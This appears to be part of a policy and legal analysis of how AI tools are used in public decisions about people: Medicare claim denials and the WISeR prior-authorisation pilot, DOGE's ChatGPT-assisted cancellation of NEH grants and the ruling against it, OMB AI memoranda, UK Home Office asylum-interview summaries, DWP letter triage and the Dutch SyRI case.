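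Suppose an 81-year-old woman is in a nursing home after breaking her hip, and a tool has predicted a stay of 16 days. On day 14 she receives a notice that payment will stop in two days. The insurer provides the detailed reasons in a second document only if she appeals, according to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*. She appeals and reads that she no longer needs daily skilled care. A medical director has approved the decision.

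The director may have read the therapy notes, seen that the patient now walks unaided, and reached that conclusion herself, or she may have seen the number 16 and looked for a sentence to justify it. The patient would receive the same letter either way. The signature identifies someone accountable for the refusal, but it is not evidence of what caused it. Experiments on recruiters and doctors have shown that people readily follow a machine's recommendation. A prediction can also influence a decision by determining when the insurer reviews the file.

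The cause of the denial may not matter much for her appeal, though. An outside reviewer can judge from the therapy notes whether her condition requires skilled care, without knowing that the tool exists. So a medical reason can be useful even when it doesn't reflect how the decision was made, provided that the patient appeals and someone checks it. It doesn't help patients who go home on day 16 because they assume the insurer must be right.

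Since January 2025, a Medicare Advantage plan that has lost such an appeal must explain what specific change in the patient's condition justifies ending coverage before trying again to stop payment, according to Acentra's *Webinar Questions and Answers*. A prediction made at admission can't show such a change. If the woman with the broken hip wins on day 16, the insurer must find something new in her notes since then to justify stopping payment on day 20. Repeating that most people like her have gone home isn't enough.

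### Medicare's WISeR pilot

On 1 January 2026 the government began a pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for only a short list of services. The pilot, called WISeR, runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which CMS suspects doctors of overusing. Private technology companies review the requests.

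The companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to a Government Accountability Office report quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS added two safeguards. A clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard is weaker than it looks, because an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the procedure and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). If a procedure costs $10,000 and the company gets 10% of the saving, it keeps $1,000 when the patient gives up after a refusal. It loses that money only if a doctor performs the procedure at her own financial risk and then wins the appeal. Few doctors will do that for an operation, so most wrong refusals would cost the company nothing.

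The launch went badly. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the pilot as "horrendous". In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

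The pilot has reduced the use of the targeted procedures. A study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA* compared the six states with others over the first six months. Steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, while untargeted services didn't change significantly, according to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. This is good evidence that the programme changed what doctors did, but it doesn't show whether the patients who went without needed the procedures, or whether AI added anything to ordinary prior authorisation. Some of the drop may come from doctors who stopped requesting approval, and their patients receive no refusal and therefore no reasons.

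In early figures from Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians had reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed, or 58%, so they were clearly not signing whatever the first stage produced. But a first stage that physicians overrule more often than not screens requests poorly, and each of those patients had to wait for the second review. The figures cover one state for a short time, and CMS hadn't published enough data to check other states. In a June letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for figures on approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals in each state.

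### If a language model reads the request

CMS invited the WISeR companies to use AI and machine learning, but little is known about the systems they chose, according to EFF. Requests come with clinical notes, which LLMs handle well, so at least one of the companies probably uses an LLM.

A tool like nH Predict predicts how many days of care a patient will need, and a person has to supply the medical reason for a denial. An LLM could write both the denial and a specific medical reason, already worded for the letter. The clinician would then approve a reason instead of writing one, so her signature would be weaker evidence that she has read the file.

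Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan covers a spinal injection only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and an LLM wrongly reports that the notes show none because it missed a scanned record on page 31. The resulting refusal is specific enough for CMS-0057-F, and the doctor can easily correct the error by sending page 31 again. The same reply would defeat the refusal even if the LLM had really been influenced by a remark that the patient often misses appointments, because the insurer can't then refuse the injection on a criterion it never published. Together, published criteria and specific reasons limit hidden influences much more when each criterion is a checkable fact than when a criterion calls for judgement, such as whether the patient is "likely to benefit".

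If the patient has an employer plan, she might also be able to see the insurer's instructions to the LLM. An instruction to reject requests with less than six weeks of physiotherapy looks very much like an internal guideline, and she could ask for a free copy.

Her appeal is less well protected. The employer-plan rules require a new decision-maker who doesn't defer to the first refusal, and any medical expert who advises on the appeal must be someone the plan didn't consult on that refusal. These requirements apply to people. If the plan has the same LLM summarise her file for both reviewers, neither will see page 31 without opening the file.

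## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT in the United States

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and films, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cancel. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. Because the dispute reached court, the public can compare the reasons ChatGPT wrote with the reasons the agency gave the people affected.

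### How DOGE chose the grants

The NEH's ordinary process produces many reasons for its decisions. Outside experts grade each application in writing, an advisory council and the agency's chair consider it, and a refused applicant can ask for the experts' comments. Every cancelled grant had already been through this process.

The scholarly associations that sued learned through discovery how DOGE reversed those decisions. The American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains that on 6 March 2026 they asked for judgment without a trial, relying on depositions and internal records. According to those records, NEH staff had first rated the agency's open grants by how far they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. DOGE then made its own selection. One of its employees gave ChatGPT short descriptions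 of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all" to DEI. Each answer had to begin with yes or no and include a brief explanation, in under 120 characters, or about twenty words.

One grant was to replace the heating and air-conditioning system at a museum in North Carolina. ChatGPT classified it as DEI, on the grounds that better conditions for the collection would help the museum serve diverse audiences. It also flagged a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour.

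DOGE put the answers in a spreadsheet and sent a list of grants to the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. He replied that some of the projects looked harmless but that the decision was DOGE's. The cancellation letters, sent under his name, said that the NEH was moving its funds in a new direction to further the president's agenda and that the government had to protect its fiscal priorities. They didn't mention ChatGPT or anything specific to the recipient's project.

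Two faults in the prompt would have made even a much better model's answers unreliable. The prompt didn't define DEI, and "at all" set the threshold so low that almost any work on history or literature could meet it, since the humanities study people and most people belong to some group. A lender chooses the cut-off on its scorecard and can say what it is, but here the model had to supply both the definition and the cut-off, and nobody could tell from a bare "yes" what they were.

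An explanation that follows "yes" can't have helped to produce it, unless the model reasoned privately beforehand. Asking for the reasons first could have let them affect the answer, though they still might not have been the real ones.

### What an agency has to be able to say

American agencies must generally act on reasons that a court can examine. This duty comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court said that an agency must look at the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found to its choice. An agency fails this test if it ignores an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence.

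The explanation must also be the one the agency relied on when it acted. The Supreme Court established this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943 and applied it again in 2020, when it rejected the first Trump administration's attempt to end protection for people who had come to the country illegally as children. The government could not defend its decision with better arguments it had thought of later.

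For grants there is a more specific rule as well. Federal regulations call for a written notice of termination that includes the reasons.

The NEH cancellations were explained in three ways. The cancellation letters cited new priorities and savings, while the sentences ChatGPT wrote cited DEI. DOGE staff later gave their own explanations in depositions. Asked about the documentary, one staff member said it concerned DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and amplified the voices of women in that culture.

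Under *Chenery*, the testimony can't justify the cancellations because it came after them. The letters came in time, but their wording applies equally well to a museum's air conditioning and a film about slave labour, so it doesn't explain why either grant was cancelled while another was kept. ChatGPT's sentences are the only reasons that were written before the decision and differ from grant to grant. To rely on those sentences, the government would have to show that an official with the authority to decide had adopted them as the agency's own. It would then have to explain why preserving a museum's collection to reach more visitors conflicts with any lawful priority.

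The Act doesn't require a person to write the reasons. If an NEH official had read the file, compared it with an LLM's draft, agreed with the draft and signed it, a court would probably treat the text as the agency's explanation, as it would a junior employee's draft. One sentence can be enough in a simple case. Courts are also fairly deferential, since they ask whether an explanation is reasonable, not whether it is the best available.

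It is much harder to establish whether the signed reason was the real one. Since *United States v. Morgan* in 1941, courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision, and have presumed that they did their work properly. One exception came in 2019, when the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it gave, enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived. But a plaintiff normally needs strong evidence of bad faith before a court will look beyond the official record.

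An agency normally compiles that record itself, so a grantee whose cancellation letter gave a polished, specific reason might never learn that an LLM had written that reason from a two-line description. Whether the prompt and the LLM's raw answer belong in the record is a new question. There is a good case for including them, because an agency has to disclose the material it considered, and a prompt is a document that anyone can run again, unlike an official's private thoughts. The NEH plaintiffs could obtain depositions and spreadsheets partly because they had also brought constitutional claims, which often depend on motive.

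### A duty without a court to enforce it

Judges have applied the reasons test to other mass cancellations. In June 2025 one judge called the directives behind cancelled health research grants "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered the government to restore some of the grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Two months later the Supreme Court paused the order to restore the money. It held, five to four, that claims over terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, though an ordinary federal court could still review the policy directives.

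The Court of Federal Claims mostly decides whether the government broke an agreement and what it owes. It has no general power to set aside a decision because the agency explained it badly. A grantee can still argue there that the agreement didn't permit the cancellation, but the lack of a proper reason is no longer enough on its own and is, at best, evidence of a breach.

The lower courts are still working out the boundary. In August 2026, a federal appeals court blocked the administration's mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants but said agencies can't be forced to pay out the grants, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026).

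The same dispute over which court should hear the claims kept Judge Colleen McMahon in New York from ruling on whether ChatGPT's sentences could count as an agency's reasons. She decided the NEH case on other grounds.

### What the court decided

McMahon blocked some of the cancellations in July 2025 while the case continued. In her final ruling, on 7 May 2026, she found that the cancellations violated the Constitution and that DOGE officials had no authority to direct them, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

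The plaintiffs made two constitutional claims. The first was that DOGE had cancelled grants because it disliked the ideas it associated with them, violating the First Amendment, which prevents the government from punishing people for their viewpoint. The second relied on the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees equal treatment by the federal government. On the second, McMahon wrote that the executive may pursue lawful priorities but can't make race, ethnicity, national origin, religion or sex "the determinative factor for its termination decisions", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

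The government's broadest defence was that a new administration can change what it pays for. This is true within limits. Nobody has a right to a humanities grant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court let the government's arts agency consider "general standards of decency" when choosing whom to fund. But in the same judgment the Court warned against using grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. The government also argued that the plaintiffs were in the wrong court and that the acting chair had approved the cancellations, though his reply to DOGE considerably weakened the latter argument.

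McMahon strongly criticised the use of ChatGPT, but her conclusions don't seem to depend on it. If DOGE staff had read the same descriptions themselves, asked the same question and written the same words in the spreadsheet, they would still have lacked authority and would still have sorted grants by whether they concerned women, Jews or Black Americans. The ruling is therefore weak support for the idea that agencies are forbidden to use an LLM to make decisions about people.

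ChatGPT's answers mattered in the case mainly as evidence. Officials who cancel a grant because of its subject rarely write that down, but the prompt required a written reason for every grant, and many of the answers named characteristics that the Constitution protects. It hardly matters here whether those reasons accurately described the model's internal process, because the officials chose the question, received an answer that referred to a protected group, and cancelled the grant. If the model had been told to write bland, lawful-sounding reasons, the plaintiffs would have had much less to show a judge, even though the same grants could have been selected.

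McMahon ordered the NEH to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money on anything else (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated*, 2026). The Authors Guild (2026), which had sued on behalf of writers and scholars with NEH grants, said it had won on every count. The reinstatement order is probably the part of the ruling most vulnerable on appeal, given how the Supreme Court treated the health research grants. The finding about DOGE's authority is safer because it doesn't depend on whether a grant is a contract.

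### What federal policy asks of agencies now

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also has rules for how agencies use AI, which it issues as memoranda. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, place such memoranda between the principles in executive orders and the daily practice of agencies, and think people often underrate them. The first, M-24-10, is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024). Its replacement, M-25-21, is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025), dated 3 April 2025, within days of the NEH's letters.

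| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Explaining the decision | Only where other law requires it | Only where other law requires it |
| Human review | Where practicable | Timely review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |

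The change of administration thus removed the duty of notice, but the earlier memorandum had never created its own duty to explain. M-25-21 says that agencies' internal policies should favour models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". But this appears in a passage about updating computer systems, next to a preference for models that need less data and computing power, and the memorandum doesn't connect it to people affected by decisions.

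Losing notice weakens the remaining appeal, because a museum director who receives a letter about fiscal priorities doesn't know there is a ChatGPT answer to review.

M-25-21's minimum practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights or access to government programmes. The definition covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, and a use can qualify even if a human makes the decision. Cancelling grants based on ChatGPT's answers would very likely qualify. But an agency could say that the model only produced a first list and that officials had other grounds, in which case the output might not be a principal basis. That argument would be less likely to succeed under Colorado's broader test.

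For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, have someone who didn't develop the system review that assessment, train the operators and monitor the results. One official must sign to accept the risk. If the agency rents a commercial model and can't inspect how it works, it must test the model another way, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers.

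That last requirement might have prevented much of what happened at the NEH. If, for example, experienced staff had sorted 100 grants and connected 25 of them with DEI, while ChatGPT connected 85, the gap would have shown that the question was far too broad. Staff could also have deleted the words about audiences, a stock phrase in grant applications, from the museum's description and asked ChatGPT again to see whether they had determined its answer.

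Agencies had until April 2026, a year in all, to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or interfere too much with critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. Small pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but they should still follow the practices where practicable.

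Another memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the purchase of LLMs. It implements an order against what the president calls "woke AI" and requires agencies to ask vendors for basic documentation about their models. This documentation may help an agency understand what it has bought, but it does not help grantees.

Nobody outside government can enforce M-25-21 directly, because it states that it creates no rights for the public. But it requires agencies to keep obeying other law, so they must still act on reasons a court can examine when they make a decision with ChatGPT. Someone refused a federal benefit can usually rely on that duty in an ordinary court, but someone who loses a grant may first have to persuade a judge that the case isn't about a contract.

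## Language models in British asylum and benefits decisions

Civil servants at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interview asylum seekers and decide whether they have a well-founded fear of persecution at home. Since April 2026, an LLM has summarised these interviews for the caseworkers who decide. A second tool answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Unlike DOGE's staff, who asked ChatGPT for a yes or no on each grant, caseworkers use the tools only for help with the file. They reach their own conclusions, write the reasons and sign the letters, which keeps the tools outside most rules on automated decisions. However, a caseworker may never learn of a fact that the summary left out.

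### What the pilots measured

The first tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The second, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises the Home Office's own notes on other countries. Those notes already condense other sources, so the campaigners behind Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* call its output summaries of summaries. The department tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025):

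| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Confidence in the output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |
| Check of the output itself | Specialists read every summary and removed 9% | None reported |

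The confidence figures come from only 26 caseworkers, so 23% is six people. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that caseworkers without the tool spent about 72 minutes on each transcript. Participants logged their own times, and the Home Office chose offices based on availability rather than how well they represented the whole system.

Specialists removed 9% of the summaries for inaccuracies or missing information before any caseworker saw them. The Home Office then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This is some evidence that vetted summaries do no obvious harm. It doesn't show what happens when a faulty summary reaches a caseworker, because specialists screened the summaries first.

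The pilot was also too small to test whether the tool affected some groups of applicants more than others, except for the most common nationality. Researchers interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries, and none thought a summary had influenced a decision. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study similarly denied that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice. Caseworkers are even less able to judge the influence of a summary, because they can't notice the effect of a fact they never read. The Home Office did not report the results of appeals against the decisions. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards.

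### What happened after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers could use the search tool from July 2025 and the summaries from April 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which reports a six-month investigation with two members of parliament. The group found that both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Current models are much stronger and might make fewer mistakes.

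Specialists no longer check every summary. They checked 203 between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 56 sent to a second review, 30 failed again. If only failures at the second review count, about 15% of the sample was unfit for use, compared with 9% in the pilot.

The two rates measure different things, though. In the pilot, specialists could reject a summary for missing information. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's description of the newer test, in which a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting to know the case or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone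 doesn't fail a summary. A fluent summary that omits a period of imprisonment might therefore pass.

Open Rights Group objects that the 203 summaries checked are only about 0.3% of the total, an estimate based on the department's caseload because the number of summaries isn't public. The small share is a weak objection to the measured failure rate, because a random sample of 203 would give that rate to within about five percentage points. It is a much stronger reason not to rely on the checks to protect applicants, since nearly every summary goes to a caseworker unchecked.

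In April, a member of parliament asked how the Home Office kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister replied that the tool had a "Human in the Loop" and could not decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). When asked about error rates, the department described the checks specialists made during the pilot (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*). Ministers also rely on caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence, which Norris cited in another answer. However, caseworkers don't have to check the tools' output against the source, according to Alsherif and Deen (2026) in *AI in Asylum Decisions*. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

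Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes were time spent reading the transcript, so the saving depends on the summary replacing some of that reading. He may overstate this a little, since people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. Still, caseworkers are unlikely to have cut their reading time by a third without skimming anything.

Caseworkers' working conditions make skimming likely. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, reports that 42% of caseworkers left in a year. In the inspector's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised quantity. Of the decisions sampled, 54% met the department's quality standard, against a target of 75%. Almost all of this evidence predates the general use of summaries, so it also supports using them, because tired people miss details late in a long transcript. But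 caseworkers who are too rushed to read a transcript properly won't have time to check a summary against it.

There is little sign so far of the promised efficiency. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly decisions after April fell by about 42% from the same period in 2025, and that the time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing and the mix of cases could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed the work.

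### From a summary to a refusal letter

Officials have no general duty under English common law to give reasons for their decisions, but since the 1990s courts have required reasons where a decision would be unfair without them. The Immigration Rules, which the Home Office applies, also explicitly require asylum refusals to state reasons "in fact and law". The reasons must be intelligible and address the main issues in dispute. Judges examine asylum refusals with particular care because a mistake can lead to someone's death.

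Suppose a trade unionist says in his interview that the police detained him twice. In March 2022 they held him overnight and he then went home. In November 2023 they held him for three weeks and beat him, after which he hid at his aunt's house until he fled in January 2024. He mentions the second detention on page 38 of the transcript, while answering a question about his aunt. The LLM's summary includes only the night in March 2022 and has him living at home until he left.

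The caseworker reads the summary, skims the transcript and refuses the claim. She writes that the claimant stayed at home for almost two years after his release, which is inconsistent with a fear of the police. This is her actual reason for refusing him, and it is specific and clear, but it is based on something he never said. The refusal letter would look the same if she had misread the transcript herself.

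The asylum applicant can at least recognise this mistake, because he knows how long the police held him. He can also point a judge to page 38, since an asylum tribunal normally considers the evidence afresh. But Amnesty UK has warned that a new bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of these decisions, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

A different omission would be harder to find. Suppose the summary includes both detentions but leaves out the name of the police station, the description of the cell and what the officers asked him. The caseworker might then write that his account was "vague and lacking in detail". He will disagree, but he can't tell that she was describing the summary and not his interview. A judge may also see the sentence as an opinion about credibility that people can reasonably dispute.

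The applicant is best placed to catch both errors. As Illingworth notes, he may correct the record of his interview but can't see the summary. Sending him the summary with the transcript would let him spot a missing detention in minutes, though he might need an interpreter. Page references would help the caseworker, but the designers left them out of the pilot version to keep it simple. The Home Office could also put known errors into summaries of old claims and count how many carry through to the decisions, much as researchers in Pakistan planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to doctors. If 150 summaries in 1,000 were faulty and caseworkers caught nine out of ten, 15 decisions would still rest on a faulty summary. Nobody has published what share of faulty summaries caseworkers catch.

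Invented evidence is easier to expose than missing evidence. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes a refusal letter that cited a policy note on Morocco. The judge found that the note appeared never to have existed. He thought the references had the hallmarks of AI but did not establish that anyone had used it, and nothing connects the letter to either approved tool. His suspicion is plausible, since Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews.

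### Why the rules on automated decisions don't reach the summary

Until 5 February 2026, British law contained the same near-ban on solely automated decisions as Article 22 of the European GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it with a general permission. An organisation may now let a computer alone make most decisions that significantly affect people, if it tells them about the decisions and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

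The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. Asylum claims usually involve such information, so the Act gives the Home Office little new freedom to automate refusals. It also gives applicants no protection, because its safeguards cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".

The caseworker is clearly involved in the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has long advised that a human reviewer should consider all the available input data and have the authority to reject a system's recommendation. A caseworker who read only the summary would fall short of that advice. But the regulator had in mind officials who approve a recommendation, and the summary doesn't contain one, so the caseworker makes the whole judgement herself from whatever facts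 she has. In June 2025 the regulator undertook to update its guidance on automated decisions and prepare a statutory code.

An asylum applicant therefore has no right under these provisions to learn that an LLM summarised his interview. In August 2026 Anna Turley, who had succeeded Norris, confirmed that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. An applicant could request his personal data, which ought to include the summary, but he would have to know to ask. The Home Office can also withhold data if disclosing it would prejudice immigration control.

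### The legal objections

Other laws apply no matter how much a human is involved. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers, sets them out. The group says the opinion opens the way to challenges by applicants, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The opinion is an argument for one side, and no court has adopted it.

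They mainly argue that a decision-maker must consider all the material facts, while the tools write new text that may leave some of them out. The Home Office replies that its caseworkers read everything and can't use the tools in isolation, which fully answers the objection if they do read everything. A monthly quality check assesses whether caseworkers have considered all the evidence, but according to Illingworth it doesn't cover the summary.

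The objection about equality is harder to answer. Public bodies must consider how their practices affect people of different races, religions and so on. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was not biased by race or sex. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools, but Alsherif and Deen note that it hasn't published them, and the department's pilot had too few cases to test for most differences between groups. GPT-4o might, for example, leave out more detail from interviews interpreted from some languages than from others, and a caseworker would not discover this by carefully reading one transcript.

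The barristers also argue that the Home Office didn't follow the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for its departments. The department confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots, which came before the guidance, but that doesn't explain the later rollouts. But the Playbook isn't legislation, so a claim based on it alone would be much weaker than one based on equality law or on a fact missing from a particular applicant's summary.

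The borders inspectorate may look into the tools. It has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, which would be useful only if they covered summaries that nobody had vetted.

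### Letters to the benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, uses AI at an even earlier stage. It receives more than 20,000 letters a day, and a system known as "white mail" reads them to find the most vulnerable-seeming people so that staff can deal with them first. The Guardian reported in early 2025 that, according to an internal assessment, the letter writers did not need to know about the system.

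A woman might write three pages about her rent and mention near the end that she stopped eating after her payments stopped. If the system misses that sentence, her letter waits in the ordinary queue. Benefit claimants can ask for written reasons for a decision and appeal against it, but nobody has made a decision about her, and all she notices is a slow reply.

The system may still be much better than reading letters in the order they arrive, which used to leave urgent ones waiting for weeks. The department could estimate how many urgent letters the system misses by having staff read a random sample of those it did not flag.

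### A public register and a secret Dutch model

One British policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers tools that only assist officials. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to follow it. A department publishes a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes the tool's purpose, its part in the decision, the data and model behind it, the human oversight and the risks. An applicant's lawyer could learn from the record that a summary exists and ask for a copy, but the record doesn't explain individual decisions.

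Departments were slow to comply, and in January 2025 a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records. The online register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, now covers bodies from the Cabinet Office to Bristol City Council, and Illingworth found that the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered summarising tools. The Home Office had one entry, about visitor visas. The department says that work on the asylum tools began before the standard became mandatory and that it is completing their records "retrospectively". That is a poor excuse for a tool it gave to all its caseworkers two years after the announcement. The standard has no penalty for late records, and a register is least useful when it omits the tools with the gravest consequences.

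Governments kept much simpler models secret too. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records on people's work, taxes, housing and benefits and flag those who might be committing fraud. It told a court in The Hague that the method involved a simple decision tree, which is normally interpretable. The judges could not verify this because the government would not disclose the risk indicators or how the model used them, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The people SyRI flagged weren't automatically told. In February 2020 the court struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life.

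SyRI only selected people for investigation, and officials decided what to do next. The court still ruled against it under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. British courts apply the same right. An asylum applicant would have a weaker case than the Dutch claimants, since the Home Office summarises an interview given for the asylum claim and doesn't search the applicant's records across government. But some of the secrecy is just as avoidable, because the Home Office could release the prompt for its summaries and refuses to. Publishing it would let lawyers check whether GPT-4o was instructed to include every detention, though it wouldn't show why the model dropped the second one.
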